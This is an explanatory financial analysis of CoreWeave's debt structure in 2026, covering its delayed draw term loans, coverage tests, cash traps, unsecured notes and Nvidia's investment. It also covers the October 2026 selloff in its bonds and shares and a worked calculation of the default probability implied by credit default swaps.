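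By late November CoreWeave had disclosed no terminations or refunds, and it said it was complying with its loan terms. US rules generally require a company to promptly report the early termination of a material contract, so a large termination would be hard to conceal for long. A refund, price cut or new delivery schedule could attract much less attention, especially if the contract stayed in force.

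## How CoreWeave borrows to build

CoreWeave funds its building with debt as well as prepayments, and it owed $24.9 billion at the end of March 2026. Nearly half was in delayed draw term loans (DDTLs), which lenders commit to in advance and pay out in stages as the company buys equipment. CoreWeave numbers these loans, starting with DDTL 1.0.

### From a signed contract to spare cash

For each loan, CoreWeave sets up a separate company, called a special-purpose subsidiary, to hold one or a few customer contracts and the machines needed to fulfil them. The subsidiary borrows the money and pledges nearly everything it owns to the lenders. Its direct parent company also pledges its shares in the subsidiary. If the subsidiary defaults, the lenders can take over a business with a paying customer rather than just used servers.

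The subsidiary draws the loan in stages as equipment arrives, which saves interest because it pays the full rate only on what it has borrowed and a small fee on what it hasn't. *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compares seven of the loan agreements, reports that the parent company sells the GPUs to the subsidiary, which pays for them with the loan. Lenders finance only a share of the cost, called the advance rate, and the parent has to find the rest.

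Once the cluster is running, the customer's payments go into the subsidiary's own account. They cover operating costs first, then interest and repayments on the loan. The subsidiary must also keep a reserve, which for the March 2026 loan, DDTL 4.0, is roughly three months of operating costs and loan payments. Only the remainder goes to the parent.

Lenders use a coverage test to check that a subsidiary brings in enough cash to cover its debt payments. The test divides the subsidiary's cash after running costs by the interest and principal due over the same period. Starting no later than July 2027, DDTL 4.0 requires a ratio of at least 1.15, or $115 of cash for every $100 due, so a subsidiary can fail the test without missing a payment.

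The cash trap is a clause that makes the subsidiary keep its spare cash instead of passing it to the parent, even if the subsidiary is paying its lenders on time. *Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong*, an essay that recommends betting against CoreWeave's unsecured debt, quotes the version in DDTL 4.0. Either the parent's bankruptcy or a material breach of the customer agreement "giving rise to termination rights" triggers it.

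Meta, the customer behind DDTL 4.0, can terminate only if CoreWeave fails to fix a breach in time, so arguably it has no termination right until that time runs out. The essay argues that the trap would close at the moment of breach, well before the customer left, but it may not close until the time to fix the breach has run out. CoreWeave redacted the service levels in the public copy, so outsiders can't tell how much downtime would count as a material breach.

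### DDTL 4.0

CoreWeave signed the DDTL 4.0 loan on 30 March 2026. The loan finances clusters at four data centre buildings, two in Ellendale and one each in Dalton and Chester, according to Proximo's *CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VII, LLC*. CoreWeave can borrow about $7.5 billion at first and $8.5 billion once the clusters are running steadily, according to its announcement. Agrawal told analysts that the company could spend the extra $1 billion on other projects.

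The main terms, from CoreWeave's filing on the loan and its quarterly report, are as follows.

| Term | DDTL 4.0 |
|---|---|
| Floating-rate part | About $4.5 billion at 2.25 percentage points over SOFR, a benchmark overnight rate |
| Fixed-rate part | About $4.0 billion at 2 points over US Treasury yields, or about 5.9% on the first draw |
| Fee on undrawn money | 0.5% a year |
| Drawing period | To June 2027 |
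| Repayment | Monthly, starting by mid-2027, with the last payment in March 2032 |
| Coverage test | At least 1.15 |
| Advance rate | Up to 90% |

Moody's rated the loan A3 and DBRS rated it A (low), both investment-grade ratings equivalent to A-minus. Intrator said in May that Fitch had given an equivalent rating. CoreWeave called the loan the first investment-grade loan secured by AI computing equipment and a customer contract.

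The lenders on CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan were mainly judging Meta's credit, because Meta's contracts with CoreWeave back the loan. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) reports that those contracts are worth at least $19 billion, more than twice what CoreWeave can borrow. Meta's September 2025 order was worth at most $14.2 billion, so other Meta orders presumably back the loan too.

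DDTL 4.0 is also non-recourse, so the lenders generally can't seek repayment from CoreWeave, Inc. if the subsidiary can't pay. The parent gives only a limited guarantee, which covers what the filing calls "bad acts". *Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong* lists these as fraud, wilful misconduct that damages the project, misappropriation of pledged assets, and putting the subsidiary into bankruptcy or consenting to it. The list doesn't include late installation or poor service.

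The lenders have accepted a thin margin for error. The essay quotes DBRS as expecting a coverage ratio of 1.20 and describing the uptime that Meta requires as "highly achievable". If CoreWeave measures the ratio in the same way, the subsidiary would fail its test if cash after running costs fell more than 4% below that expectation, and a shortfall of more than 17% would leave it unable to make its payments from current income. The essay wrongly calls A (low) the floor of investment grade, since DBRS has three lower investment-grade ratings. It is more convincing in its broader argument that a problem too small to hurt the lenders could still cut off the parent's cash.

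CoreWeave put the cost of the loan at under 6%, but its quarterly report gives an effective rate of 7%. Fees probably explain most of the difference. CoreWeave recorded $142 million of financing costs, which add about half a percentage point a year if it draws the whole loan and more if it doesn't.

### Financing $1 billion of equipment

Suppose a subsidiary needs $1 billion of equipment for a five-year contract that pays $340 million a year, roughly the earlier hypothetical cluster scaled up. Running costs are $70 million a year, leaving $270 million. The subsidiary borrows at 6% and repays in five equal yearly payments.

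In the second case, the customer prepays $250 million, or about 15% of the contract, and pays $50 million less in each of the five years.

| $ million | 70% advance rate | 90% advance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | 700 | 900 |
| Parent must find, without a prepayment | 300 | 100 |
| Parent must find, with a $250 million prepayment | 50 | Nothing; 150 left over |
| Yearly loan payment | 166 | 214 |
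| Coverage ratio without a prepayment | 1.62 | 1.26 |
| Coverage ratio with a prepayment | 1.32 | 1.03 |

Raising the advance rate from 70% to 90% cuts the parent's share by two-thirds, which matters a great deal to a company planning to spend more than $30 billion in a year. If the parent borrows its share at 9.75%, the combined first-year interest also falls, from about $71 million to about $64 million.

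But the larger loan leaves less room for a drop in the customer's payments. If poor service cut those payments by 10%, the coverage ratio without a prepayment would fall to 1.42 on the smaller loan and to 1.10 on the larger one, which is below the 1.15 that DDTL 4.0 requires.

A customer prepayment spent on servers at the start isn't available to repay lenders later, because the customer pays each dollar only once. At a 90% advance rate, the prepayment would more than cover the parent's share of the cost, but the coverage ratio would drop to 1.03. A lender that required 1.15 would cut the loan from $900 million to about $806 million, so the $250 million prepayment would raise only about $156 million of extra cash.

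Prepayments are still an attractive source of funds. CoreWeave pays no cash interest on them, and a customer that has already paid has a strong reason to want the cluster finished. At the end of March, CoreWeave had about $9 billion of deferred revenue and customer liabilities on its balance sheet. Some of the deferred revenue may reflect bills that customers hadn't yet paid, but customers had probably still put in more than the company's $4.8 billion of shareholders' equity. The main drawback is that some customers can ask for their money back if CoreWeave fails to deliver.

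### The older loans and DDTL 5.0

CoreWeave used to borrow at much higher rates. At the end of March, the effective rate was 15% on DDTL 1.0, 11% on DDTL 2.0, and 9% on both DDTL 2.1 and DDTL 3.0. The most expensive borrowing was the non-investment-grade part of DDTL 2.0, which presumably financed contracts with less creditworthy customers. That part had a margin of 13 percentage points over SOFR and an advance rate of only 60%, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

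DDTL 4.0 improved on CoreWeave's earlier loans by offering better pricing and requiring no general guarantee from the parent. It didn't let CoreWeave borrow a larger share of the equipment's cost than before, because the investment-grade part of DDTL 2.0 already had a 90% advance rate.

DDTL 2.0 and 2.1 must also be repaid quickly. Each quarter, the subsidiary must repay enough to keep the cash expected from its contracts at 1.40 times the remaining debt payments, or to keep the loan below a set share of the GPUs' depreciated cost, whichever requires the larger repayment. CoreWeave repaid $1.8 billion of DDTL 2.0 in the first half of 2026, more than a third of the loan's balance at the start of the year. Repaying this expensive debt lowers the interest bill but uses cash the parent could have spent on new clusters.

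In September 2025, CoreWeave's lenders added a clause to DDTL 2.1 that limits what the company can concede to customers. If CoreWeave agrees to a lower price or a shorter contract, the repayment schedule stays the same unless the lenders agree to change it. Without their consent, CoreWeave has to cover the difference from other sources.

DDTL 3.0, which finances capacity for OpenAI, is one example of how lenders respond to delays. On 31 December 2025, its lenders postponed the first coverage test to October 2027 because deliveries were late, according to *Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong*. They also temporarily lowered the cash the subsidiary had to hold and, until October 2026, let CoreWeave fix any failed test by putting in more money. These changes are evidence of operational stress, as the essay argues, but postponing a test until the clusters are open is also a sensible response to a late building,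 and the lenders had a parent guarantee on at least part of the loan. DDTL 4.0's lenders have no such guarantee, so they may be less patient.

In May 2026 CoreWeave closed DDTL 5.0, a $3.1 billion delayed-draw term loan for its contracts with OpenAI and Cohere. Moody's rated it Ba2 and Fitch BB+, both below investment grade, according to CoreWeave (2026). Friedman calculates in *CoreWeave Issued Yet More Debt* that the floating-rate margin was 2.25 points wider than on DDTL 4.0, which makes it about 4.5 points over SOFR. That was after strong demand let CoreWeave cut the price by half a point during the sale.

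CoreWeave, Inc. guarantees DDTL 5.0 but not DDTL 4.0, yet lenders charged twice the margin on the guaranteed loan. Evidently the customer's credit mattered much more to lenders than CoreWeave's. Agrawal expects non-recourse loans to become the norm for investment-grade customers, which seems realistic, but that would do little to help finance the part of the backlog that comes from AI companies without such ratings. In August, DDTL 5.5 still came with a parent guarantee and a stricter coverage test of 1.35, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026).

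### The notes of April 2026

CoreWeave borrowed at 9.75% two weeks after signing DDTL 4.0 at about 5.9%. It sold $1.75 billion of notes due in 2031, $500 million more than it first planned, and completed the sale on 14 April. It sold another $1 billion on the same terms the following week, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.75 Billion Notes Offerings* (2026). Interest on the $2.75 billion is $268 million a year, about $106 million more than at DDTL 4.0's fixed rate.

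The notes are unsecured debt of the parent company, CoreWeave, Inc., so no specific machines or contracts serve as collateral. Noteholders depend on the cash that subsidiaries send to the parent after paying their own lenders. If a subsidiary fails, its lenders have first claim on its assets. If the parent has guaranteed the loan, those lenders can then claim any shortfall from the parent alongside the noteholders.

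Rating agencies gave low ratings to earlier notes in this position, which CoreWeave sold in May 2025. Moody's rated them B1, according to Investing.com's *CoreWeave gets Ba3 CFR from Moody’s, $1.5bn senior unsecured notes rated B1* (2025). That is seven steps below DDTL 4.0's A3. S&P Global Ratings' *CoreWeave Inc. Assigned 'B+' Issuer Credit Rating, Outlook Stable* (2025) gave the notes a B and a recovery rating of 5, which means S&P expected holders to get back only 10% to 30% of their money after a default. S&P raised its outlook on the company from stable to positive in spring 2026.

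CoreWeave needs unsecured debt because its cheaper loans cover only some of its costs. DDTL 4.0 is mainly for Meta's clusters, and even at a 90% advance rate the parent company has to fund the other 10%. It also pays for overheads, interest on its own notes and part of the cost of developing new data centres.

In April CoreWeave also sold $4 billion of convertible notes due in 2032. They pay only 1.75% interest because holders can exchange them for shares if the share price rises far enough. CoreWeave spent $492 million of the proceeds on options that reduce the resulting dilution, so the notes cost it more than the 1.75% interest. It raised another $1 billion that month by selling shares to Jane Street at $109 each. CoreWeave then repaid the $1.5 billion it owed on its revolving credit facility, a bank loan it can draw and repay as needed.

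Luke Yang, an equity analyst at Morningstar, told Fortune (2026) that the interest rates and ratings of successive DDTLs had improved and that creditors were becoming more comfortable with neoclouds. *Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong* objects that the parent's own borrowing costs hadn't improved. Both are right, because they describe different debt. The notes CoreWeave sold in 2025 had effective rates of about 10%, close to what it paid in April 2026. On the May call, Intrator said the company's average cost of debt had fallen by about 0.8 percentage points since the start of the year. Borrowing more against Meta's contracts or selling convertible notes can lower that average even if lenders don't think any better of CoreWeave itself.

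### Debt at 31 March 2026

Before the April sales, CoreWeave owed the following amounts.

| Debt | Principal ($m) | Effective interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| DDTL 1.0 | 1,438 | 15% |
| DDTL 2.0 | 4,425 | 11% |
| DDTL 2.1 | 3,000 | 9% |
| DDTL 3.0 | 1,700 | 9% |
| DDTL 4.0 | 1,260 | 7% |
| Unsecured notes due 2030 and 2031 | 3,750 | 10% |
| Convertible notes due 2031 | 2,588 | 2% |
| Revolving credit facility | 1,500 | 6% |
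| Financing from equipment makers and a software supplier | 5,036 | 10% |
| Other | 452 | 7–12% |
| Total principal | 25,149 | |
| Less discounts and issuance costs | (290) | |
| Debt on the balance sheet | 24,859 | |

CoreWeave, Inc. guarantees DDTL 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1, which total $8.9 billion. According to Cape Fear Advisors, it guarantees only one of the two borrowers on DDTL 3.0. DDTL 4.0, the non-recourse loan, made up 5% of the company's debt at the end of March. Including the unguaranteed part of DDTL 3.0, at most 12% of the debt had no general parent guarantee. That share would grow as CoreWeave drew the rest of DDTL 4.0.

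Agrawal said the non-recourse structure left CoreWeave, Inc. and its lenders unaffected. That is fair with respect to losses, since DDTL 4.0's lenders can't pursue the parent for a shortfall. But the parent's creditors also rely on cash from the Meta clusters, and the cash trap can keep that cash from reaching the parent.

About $7.5 billion of the debt was due within a year. Nearly all of that was instalments on the DDTLs and money owed to equipment makers, because the revolving facility ran until 2029 and the large notes until 2030 or later. Another $171 million was notes that CoreWeave had issued to buy a company and settled in shares in April.

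Repaying debt in instalments is safer in one respect than repaying it all at once, because the debt shrinks while the customer is still under contract. But more than 60% of CoreWeave's debt outstanding in March was due by the end of 2028, including $6.1 billion in the last nine months of 2026, or about $2 billion a quarter. Its adjusted EBITDA in the first quarter was less than $1.2 billion, and it also had interest to pay. At that rate, the clusters already running in March couldn't have covered the repayments, so CoreWeave needed to open new clusters, get prepayments from customers or borrow more.

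CoreWeave had $11.1 billion of liquidity, but $8.8 billion of that was undrawn loans. Most of the undrawn money was in DDTL 4.0, which is mainly for equipment under the Meta contract, so CoreWeave couldn't simply use it to pay off an older loan.

### Nvidia's money

Nvidia, CoreWeave's only GPU supplier, is also a shareholder. In January 2026 it bought about 23 million new CoreWeave shares for $2 billion, or $87.20 each. That purchase alone gave it a little over 4% of the company. The companies also agreed to speed up construction of more than 5 gigawatts of data centres by 2030. Nvidia's $6.3 billion agreement to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity runs until 2032.

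Critics call this kind of arrangement circular financing. Nvidia gives a customer money, the customer buys Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia records the purchase as revenue. If CoreWeave can't find enough customers, Nvidia rents the chips back. Sales could then keep growing for a while even without demand from other companies, and the higher sales would support both companies' share prices.

Nvidia told analysts in a November 2025 memo that it doesn't rely on vendor financing to increase revenue and that its strategic investments are small compared with its sales. Intrator defended such deals the following month, saying companies were working together to deal with a sharp change in supply and demand. On the May 2026 call, he said CoreWeave could secure sites on a huge scale "independent of any support from NVIDIA or anyone else".

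The amounts support part of this defence. CoreWeave spent $7.7 billion on property and equipment in the first quarter, so Nvidia's $2 billion would have paid for less than four weeks of that spending. Lenders, customers and other investors supplied far more. The capacity agreement averages less than $1 billion a year, while CoreWeave's first-quarter revenue was equivalent to $8.3 billion a year. CoreWeave was also nearly sold out, so Nvidia had little unsold capacity to buy.

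$2 billion of share capital can support much more than $2 billion of chip purchases. At a 70% advance rate, the parent needs $300 million for each $1 billion of equipment, so $2 billion would support about $6.7 billion of equipment. At 90%, it would support $20 billion. CoreWeave had other uses for the money, and part of any equipment budget goes to suppliers other than Nvidia. Still, a small investment from Nvidia can help produce a much larger order for its chips, and comparing the investment with Nvidia's total revenue doesn't capture this effect.

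The criticism that this financing is circular has more force for OpenAI than for Meta, which can pay for its clusters out of its advertising business. Nvidia has invested in both CoreWeave, which buys its chips, and OpenAI, which rents them, and both companies still need outside investors to keep providing more money.

Nvidia's support may also become less reliable if demand for AI computing falls, which is when CoreWeave would most need it. The fall would reduce Nvidia's chip sales and the value of its CoreWeave shares, just as the capacity agreement required it to start paying for CoreWeave's unsold capacity.

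## May to October 2026: more debt, then a fall in the bonds and shares

CoreWeave's debt grew by about $10 billion between March and June 2026. The second quarter was better than the first on most measures, and the shares rose 19% after CoreWeave reported the results. Two months later, its bonds and shares fell sharply, largely because investors doubted that it could afford to keep borrowing on that scale.

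### The second quarter

CoreWeave (2026) published the results on 11 August.

| $ million | Q2 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,212 | 2,078 | 2,575 |
| Operating income (loss) | 19 | (144) | (49) |
| Interest expense, net | (267) | (536) | (640) |
| Other income, net | 6 | 24 | 125 |
| Income tax | (48) | (84) | (62) |
| Net loss | (290) | (740) | (626) |
| Adjusted EBITDA | 753 | 1,157 | 1,510 |
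| Adjusted operating income | 200 | 21 | 128 |

The net loss was $114 million smaller than in the first quarter because other income was $101 million higher and the tax charge was lower. The operating result improved by $95 million, but a $104 million rise in interest more than offset that. CoreWeave's adjusted net loss, which apparently leaves out most of the other income, only fell from $589 million to $567 million.

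The adjusted operating margin rose from 1% to 5%, which supports what Agrawal, the chief financial officer, had said about the margin in May. It rose even though much of the new capacity had barely begun to bring in revenue. On CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Agrawal said more than 300 of the quarter's nearly 500 new megawatts had arrived in June.

Operations brought in $679 million of cash, down from $2,984 million in the first quarter, when Microsoft paid much of what it owed. Excluding changes in working capital, the inflow grew from $968 million to $1,212 million, about as fast as revenue. CoreWeave spent $6.4 billion on property and equipment, so it needed $5.7 billion from elsewhere. It borrowed $13.5 billion, repaid $3.9 billion and finished the quarter with $6.9 billion of cash, of which $1.4 billion was restricted.

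CoreWeave's balance sheet showed $35.1 billion of debt and $5.0 billion of shareholders' equity at the end of June. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026) gives $35.6 billion of debt, which is probably the principal before discounts and issuance costs. Only $3.7 billion of the debt was non-recourse.

### Why the backlog grew so little

The backlog rose from $99.4 billion to about $104 billion. With the quarter's revenue added back, the increase in contracted revenue was roughly $7 billion, compared with $34.7 billion in the first quarter.

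The difference between the two quarters comes mostly from when a few very large contracts were signed. If Meta had signed its $21 billion order one day later, the backlog would have grown by about $14 billion in the first quarter and $28 billion in the second. CoreWeave signed more than $25 billion of net new commitments in the early weeks of the third quarter, too late to be included in the June figure. One quarter's change in backlog is therefore a poor measure of demand.

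Agrawal also said that more than half of the backlog came from contracts under which CoreWeave had started delivering. He expected such contracts to make up more than two-thirds of the June backlog by the end of the year. This gives some reassurance about construction delays, but a contract counts in full once the first part of its capacity opens, so the share of capacity running was probably lower.

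### A larger building plan

CoreWeave raised all its main forecasts for 2026 in August.

| | May forecast | August forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $12–13 billion | $12.4–13.2 billion |
| Adjusted operating income | $900 million–1.1 billion | $960 million–1.15 billion |
| Capital expenditure | $31–35 billion | $35–39 billion |
| Active power at year end | More than 1.7 GW | More than 1.85 GW |
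| Annualised revenue at year end | $18–19 billion | $18.5–19.5 billion |

The midpoint of CoreWeave's capital expenditure forecast rose by $4 billion, while the midpoint of its revenue forecast rose by $300 million. Agrawal attributed the extra spending to recent contract wins and to capacity that CoreWeave now expected to deliver in 2026. Much of that capacity would open too late to earn much before January, so the smaller rise in revenue isn't a sign of poor returns, but CoreWeave had to fund the spending before the revenue arrived.

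CoreWeave had spent $16.2 billion in the first half by its own measure, so its new forecast implied another $19 billion to $23 billion in the second. It expected $860 million to $940 million of interest in the third quarter, about four times the $200 million to $260 million of adjusted operating income it forecast for the quarter.

Even so, the shares jumped 19% the day after the results, Axios reported. They had closed at $88.19 the day before the results, 52% below their record. In *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*, Gerut (2026) noted that some investors still feared the company's $46.7 billion of property and equipment, most of it GPUs, would lose value quickly.

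### The June notes

In June CoreWeave sold $1.25 billion of unsecured notes at 9.625% and €2 billion at 8.5%, all due in July 2032 (CoreWeave, 2026). Buyers paid face value, so the dollar notes yielded their 9.625% coupon at issue, not the 9.675% that EconoTimes reports for the June bonds.

The euro sale was CoreWeave's first and gave it a second group of lenders. The dollar rate was almost the same as the 9.75% on the April notes. The June sale brought the quarter's unsecured and convertible borrowing, including April's notes and convertibles, to more than $10 billion, all owed by the parent company.

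### DDTL 5.5 and the two-year gap

On 10 August CoreWeave closed DDTL 5.5, a $2.6 billion delayed draw term loan. Its earlier delayed draw loans relied on customer contracts that lasted until the loans were due. DDTL 5.5 matures in September 2031, about five years after it closed, but the contracts behind it average about three years, according to CoreWeave (2026). The customers reportedly include Anthropic, Jane Street and Hudson River Trading.

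When those contracts end, CoreWeave can renew them or rent the capacity to someone else if it meets conditions in the credit agreement. Repaying the last part of the loan therefore depends on how much CoreWeave can earn from three-year-old chips.

In the earlier example, $1 billion of equipment rents for $340 million a year and costs $70 million to run. If the subsidiary borrows $700 million at 9%, roughly DDTL 5.5's rate, and repays it in five equal yearly payments of $180 million, it still owes $317 million, or 45% of the loan, after three years, when the customer is free to leave.

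The subsidiary then has to rent out the machines again. If the new rent is more than 8% below the old one, the subsidiary fails the 1.35 coverage test that DDTL 5.5 sets. If the rent is more than 26% lower, it can't make its loan payments from current income. In the milder of the two earlier scenarios, chip rents halve over five years and the second contract pays $224 million a year, leaving the subsidiary $26 million a year short. CoreWeave guarantees the loan, so it would have to pay the difference.

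CoreWeave argues that the risk is worth taking because shorter contracts bring in more customers at higher prices. Intrator, the chief executive, told analysts that ordinary businesses tend to want computing for two or three years, a market CoreWeave couldn't easily serve while lenders insisted on longer contracts. More business customers would also make CoreWeave less dependent on Meta and OpenAI. And if rents keep rising, shorter contracts let it raise its prices sooner.

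Whether a shorter contract's higher price is enough depends on the price at renewal. If a three-year customer pays 10% more than a five-year one, it pays $374 million a year. If the machines then rent for $340 million a year for the last two years, CoreWeave collects about $100 million more over five years than from a single five-year contract. If they rent for $224 million a year, it collects about $130 million less. To break even in that case, it would have needed a premium of about 23%. CoreWeave said shorter contracts "often command higher prices" but did not say how much higher.

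The evidence on renewals was favourable but thin. Agrawal cited a contract for A100 chips, a 2020 design, that runs into 2029 at what he called an attractive price. Intrator said older chips were renting for at least as much as they had years earlier. But Agrawal said only a very limited part of the fleet was coming up for renewal, so few customers had yet had to decide whether to renew.

Lenders charged 5.5 percentage points over SOFR for DDTL 5.5, up from 4.5 for DDTL 5.0, the similar loan CoreWeave had closed in May, although Moody's and Fitch gave the two loans the same ratings. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*, treats the extra point as the first market price for what used GPUs are worth. The newer loan had a more varied group of customers and a slightly shorter life, which should both have lowered its margin, so the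 obvious reason for the higher margin is that the loan outlasts the customer contracts.

The loan's timing probably also made it more expensive. Agrawal said it priced in one of the year's most dislocated weeks for credit, and that CoreWeave's spreads had since narrowed. The Energy Mag reports that the banks first offered the loan at a margin of 4.25 to 4.5 points and a price of 99 cents on the dollar, then raised the margin to as much as 5.5 points and cut the price to 97 cents. At first, the banks evidently expected lenders to charge nothing extra for the gap. Because some of the increase was probably compensation for a bad week, the extra point is better read as an upper limit on the price of renewal risk, at least before counting the deeper discount.

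### The week of 12 October

Credit investors grew more worried about CoreWeave well before its shares fell. One sign was the price of credit default swaps (CDS), which insure lenders against a borrower's default. At the end of June, insuring CoreWeave's debt for five years cost about 547 basis points a year, or $547,000 a year for $10 million of bonds. On Monday 12 October it cost almost 881 basis points, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026).

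Heavy selling of the bonds began on Tuesday and continued on Wednesday 14 October. That morning the government reported higher September inflation than economists had expected. *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) reports that the yield on ten-year US Treasury bonds briefly rose above 5.3%. CoreWeave's 9.75% notes due in October 2031 traded at 81 cents on the dollar, a yield of more than 15%. Some buyers had paid 102 cents for the same notes in April (CoreWeave, 2026).

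The yield rises when the price falls because the payments stay the same. A buyer who pays 81 cents receives 9.75 cents a year, or 12% of the purchase price. If CoreWeave repays the notes in full, the buyer also gains 19 cents over five years, which brings the total return to a little over 15% a year.

CoreWeave's shares fell 15.5% on Wednesday, their worst day since February. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Shares of Oracle, neoclouds drop on CoreWeave debt concerns* that the fall spread to Oracle and other neoclouds. Semiconductor shares fell for the sixth session in a row.

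The shares fell another 6% before the market opened on Thursday. The yield on the 2031 notes passed 16%, which corresponds to a price of about 79 cents on the dollar, and the cost of default insurance reached around 1,000 basis points, according to Reuters' *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026). Reuters put CoreWeave's debt at around $50 billion, which is far above the June figure but close to the balance sheet's combined total for debt and leases then. Borrowing since June could also explain part of the difference.

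By Friday's close the shares had lost more than 25% in five trading days, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yield Briefly Tops 16% as Earnings Week Begins* (2026). Besides Wednesday's drop, they must have lost at least 11% over the other four days combined.

### Interest rates, AI borrowing and CoreWeave itself

Phillips and Peck found no clear trigger for Wednesday's selling but suspected that rising interest rates contributed. The Federal Reserve had raised its benchmark rate in September for the first time since 2023, and investors expected more increases. When Treasury yields rise, older fixed-rate bonds lose value, whoever issued them.

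The price of default insurance depends mainly on the borrower, so it helps separate worries about credit from the effect of higher interest rates. CoreWeave's June dollar notes yielded 9.625% at issue and about 15% in mid-October, an increase of 5.4 percentage points. Over nearly the same period, the cost of default insurance rose by about 4.5 points. On this rough measure, higher interest rates account for about one point of the increase in yield and doubts about repayment for the rest.

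The timing also shows that the inflation report can't have been the main cause of the selling, though it may have set off some of it. About three-quarters of the increase in insurance costs since June had happened by Monday, two days before the report. Treasury yields rose on Wednesday morning but lost that gain by the end of the day, apparently because nervous investors were buying government bonds for safety, while CoreWeave's yield kept climbing into Thursday.

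Some of the doubts concerned AI borrowers in general. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026) reports that sales of dollar project-finance bonds, many of them for data centres, had reached $106 billion in 2026, nearly three times the total for 2025. Global sales for such projects could exceed $300 billion in 2027. Investors who already own many such bonds want a lower price to buy more, and they mark down the ones they hold when they expect many new issues. Lenders had also reworked a $5 billion loan to Volta Infrastructure, an AI cloud startup, and its final yield was above the 11% they first discussed.

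CoreWeave's bonds still fell much further than those of comparable borrowers. High-yield data centre bonds dropped from an average of 101 cents in June to nearly 95, a loss of about 6 cents. CoreWeave's 2031 notes were probably worth about face value in June, when investors accepted 9.625% on similar notes, so they had lost about 19 cents by Wednesday. Perhaps a third of that loss, including the effect of higher rates, was common to data centre borrowers, and the rest was specific to CoreWeave.

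The wider high-yield market was under much less strain. Its average yield was 8.41% on Wednesday, an 18-month high, but most of that was the Treasury yield. On Tuesday the average high-yield bond paid 3.16 percentage points more than Treasuries, while bonds rated CCC, near the bottom of the scale, paid 12.67 points more. CoreWeave's notes paid about 10 points more, somewhat below the CCC average but much closer to it than to the average for all high-yield bonds. Brian Therien, an analyst at Edward Jones, told MarketWatch that CoreWeave's bonds were rated above CCC but were "trading more like triple-C".

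Some investors worried more about how much CoreWeave might borrow over the next 18 months than about a sudden change in its credit quality, according to EconoTimes. Craig Manchuck, a bond manager at Osterweis Capital Management, told MarketWatch that the selloff had raised worries that CoreWeave had borrowed too much too fast and could become unable to raise more money. No missed payment, lost customer or downgrade seems to have set off the fall.

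David Royal, chief investment officer at Thrivent, said of AI borrowers that "you can't refinance it at 15%". CoreWeave's existing notes have fixed rates, and the large issues don't fall due until 2030 or later, so refinancing them was a distant problem. Customers' payments under existing contracts were meant to repay most of the debt due sooner.

New borrowing was the more pressing problem. If lenders covered 70% to 90% of the equipment CoreWeave planned to buy in the second half of 2026, the parent would need to provide roughly $2 billion to $7 billion. It had $5.5 billion of unrestricted cash at the end of June, and customers were still prepaying. So CoreWeave could probably have got through 2026 without selling unsecured notes at 15%, but it also had $7.5 billion of debt due within a year and a larger programme to fund in 2027. Raising $3.5 billion at 15% instead of June's dollar rate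 would cost about $190 million more a year, more than CoreWeave's adjusted operating income for the second quarter.

CoreWeave had other ways to raise money. It was considering more investment-grade debt, which insurers could buy. A fall in the price of CoreWeave's own bonds affects this kind of debt less, but the debt doesn't cover the parent company's share of the cost.

### The company's reply and the investors who held

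Intrator wrote to staff on Wednesday that a new type of technology company would go through periods when "the market misunderstands and acts irrationally". He said he was confident in the business model. CoreWeave told MarketWatch that its backlog "more than supports all of our debt obligations" and that it was confident in its funding.

The claim about the backlog is plausible, but it leaves out the cost of delivering the service. At the second quarter's adjusted EBITDA margin of 59%, $104 billion of revenue would leave about $61 billion for equipment, interest and debt repayments, well above the $35.6 billion CoreWeave owed in June. But the company still had to buy some of the machines it needed to earn that revenue, and it would borrow more to do so. The subsidiaries' lenders also get paid before the parent's creditors. Even if the backlog eventually brings in enough to repay every lender,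 the cash may not arrive in time for a particular payment.

Some shareholders agreed with Intrator. In Fortune's *CoreWeave investor explains* (Edwards, 2026), Evan Schlossman, a principal at Neostellar Capital, which holds a stake in CoreWeave, argued that the critics were wrong. As a shareholder, Schlossman had an interest in persuading others, though his fund could have sold its stake if it doubted the company.

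Shareholders and noteholders can also reasonably respond differently to the same facts. If CoreWeave borrows heavily and the new clusters do well, shareholders keep the gains and noteholders receive only their 9.75%. If the clusters do badly, both lose, and noteholders may have to compete with more lenders for what is left.

### The 63% chance of default

Reuters reported that insurance against a CoreWeave default cost around 1,000 basis points, which implied a nearly 63% chance of default within five years. This figure comes from a standard formula and depends heavily on how much lenders are assumed to recover.

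Suppose the insurance costs a share *s* of the insured debt each year. After a default, lenders recover a share *R* of the debt and the seller of the insurance pays the rest, 1 − *R*. If the chance of default each year is *h*, the seller loses an average of about *h* × (1 − *R*) a year. A seller who expects to break even charges that amount, so *h* ≈ *s* / (1 − *R*).

If that yearly risk stays constant, the chance that the company survives *T* years is exp(−*hT*), where exp is the exponential function. The chance of a default within *T* years is therefore about:

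1 − exp(−*sT* / (1 − *R*))

At 1,000 basis points, *s* is 0.10. Over five years with a recovery of 50%, the exponent is −0.10 × 5 / 0.50, or −1, and the probability of default is 63%. Reuters' figure therefore corresponds to a 50% recovery. Analysts more often assume a 40% recovery for unsecured debt, which gives a probability of about 57%.

| Yearly cost of insurance | 20% recovery | 40% recovery | 50% recovery |
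|---|---|---|---|
| 547 basis points (end of June) | 29% | 37% | 42% |
| 881 basis points (12 October) | 42% | 52% | 59% |
| 1,000 basis points (15 October) | 46% | 57% | 63% |

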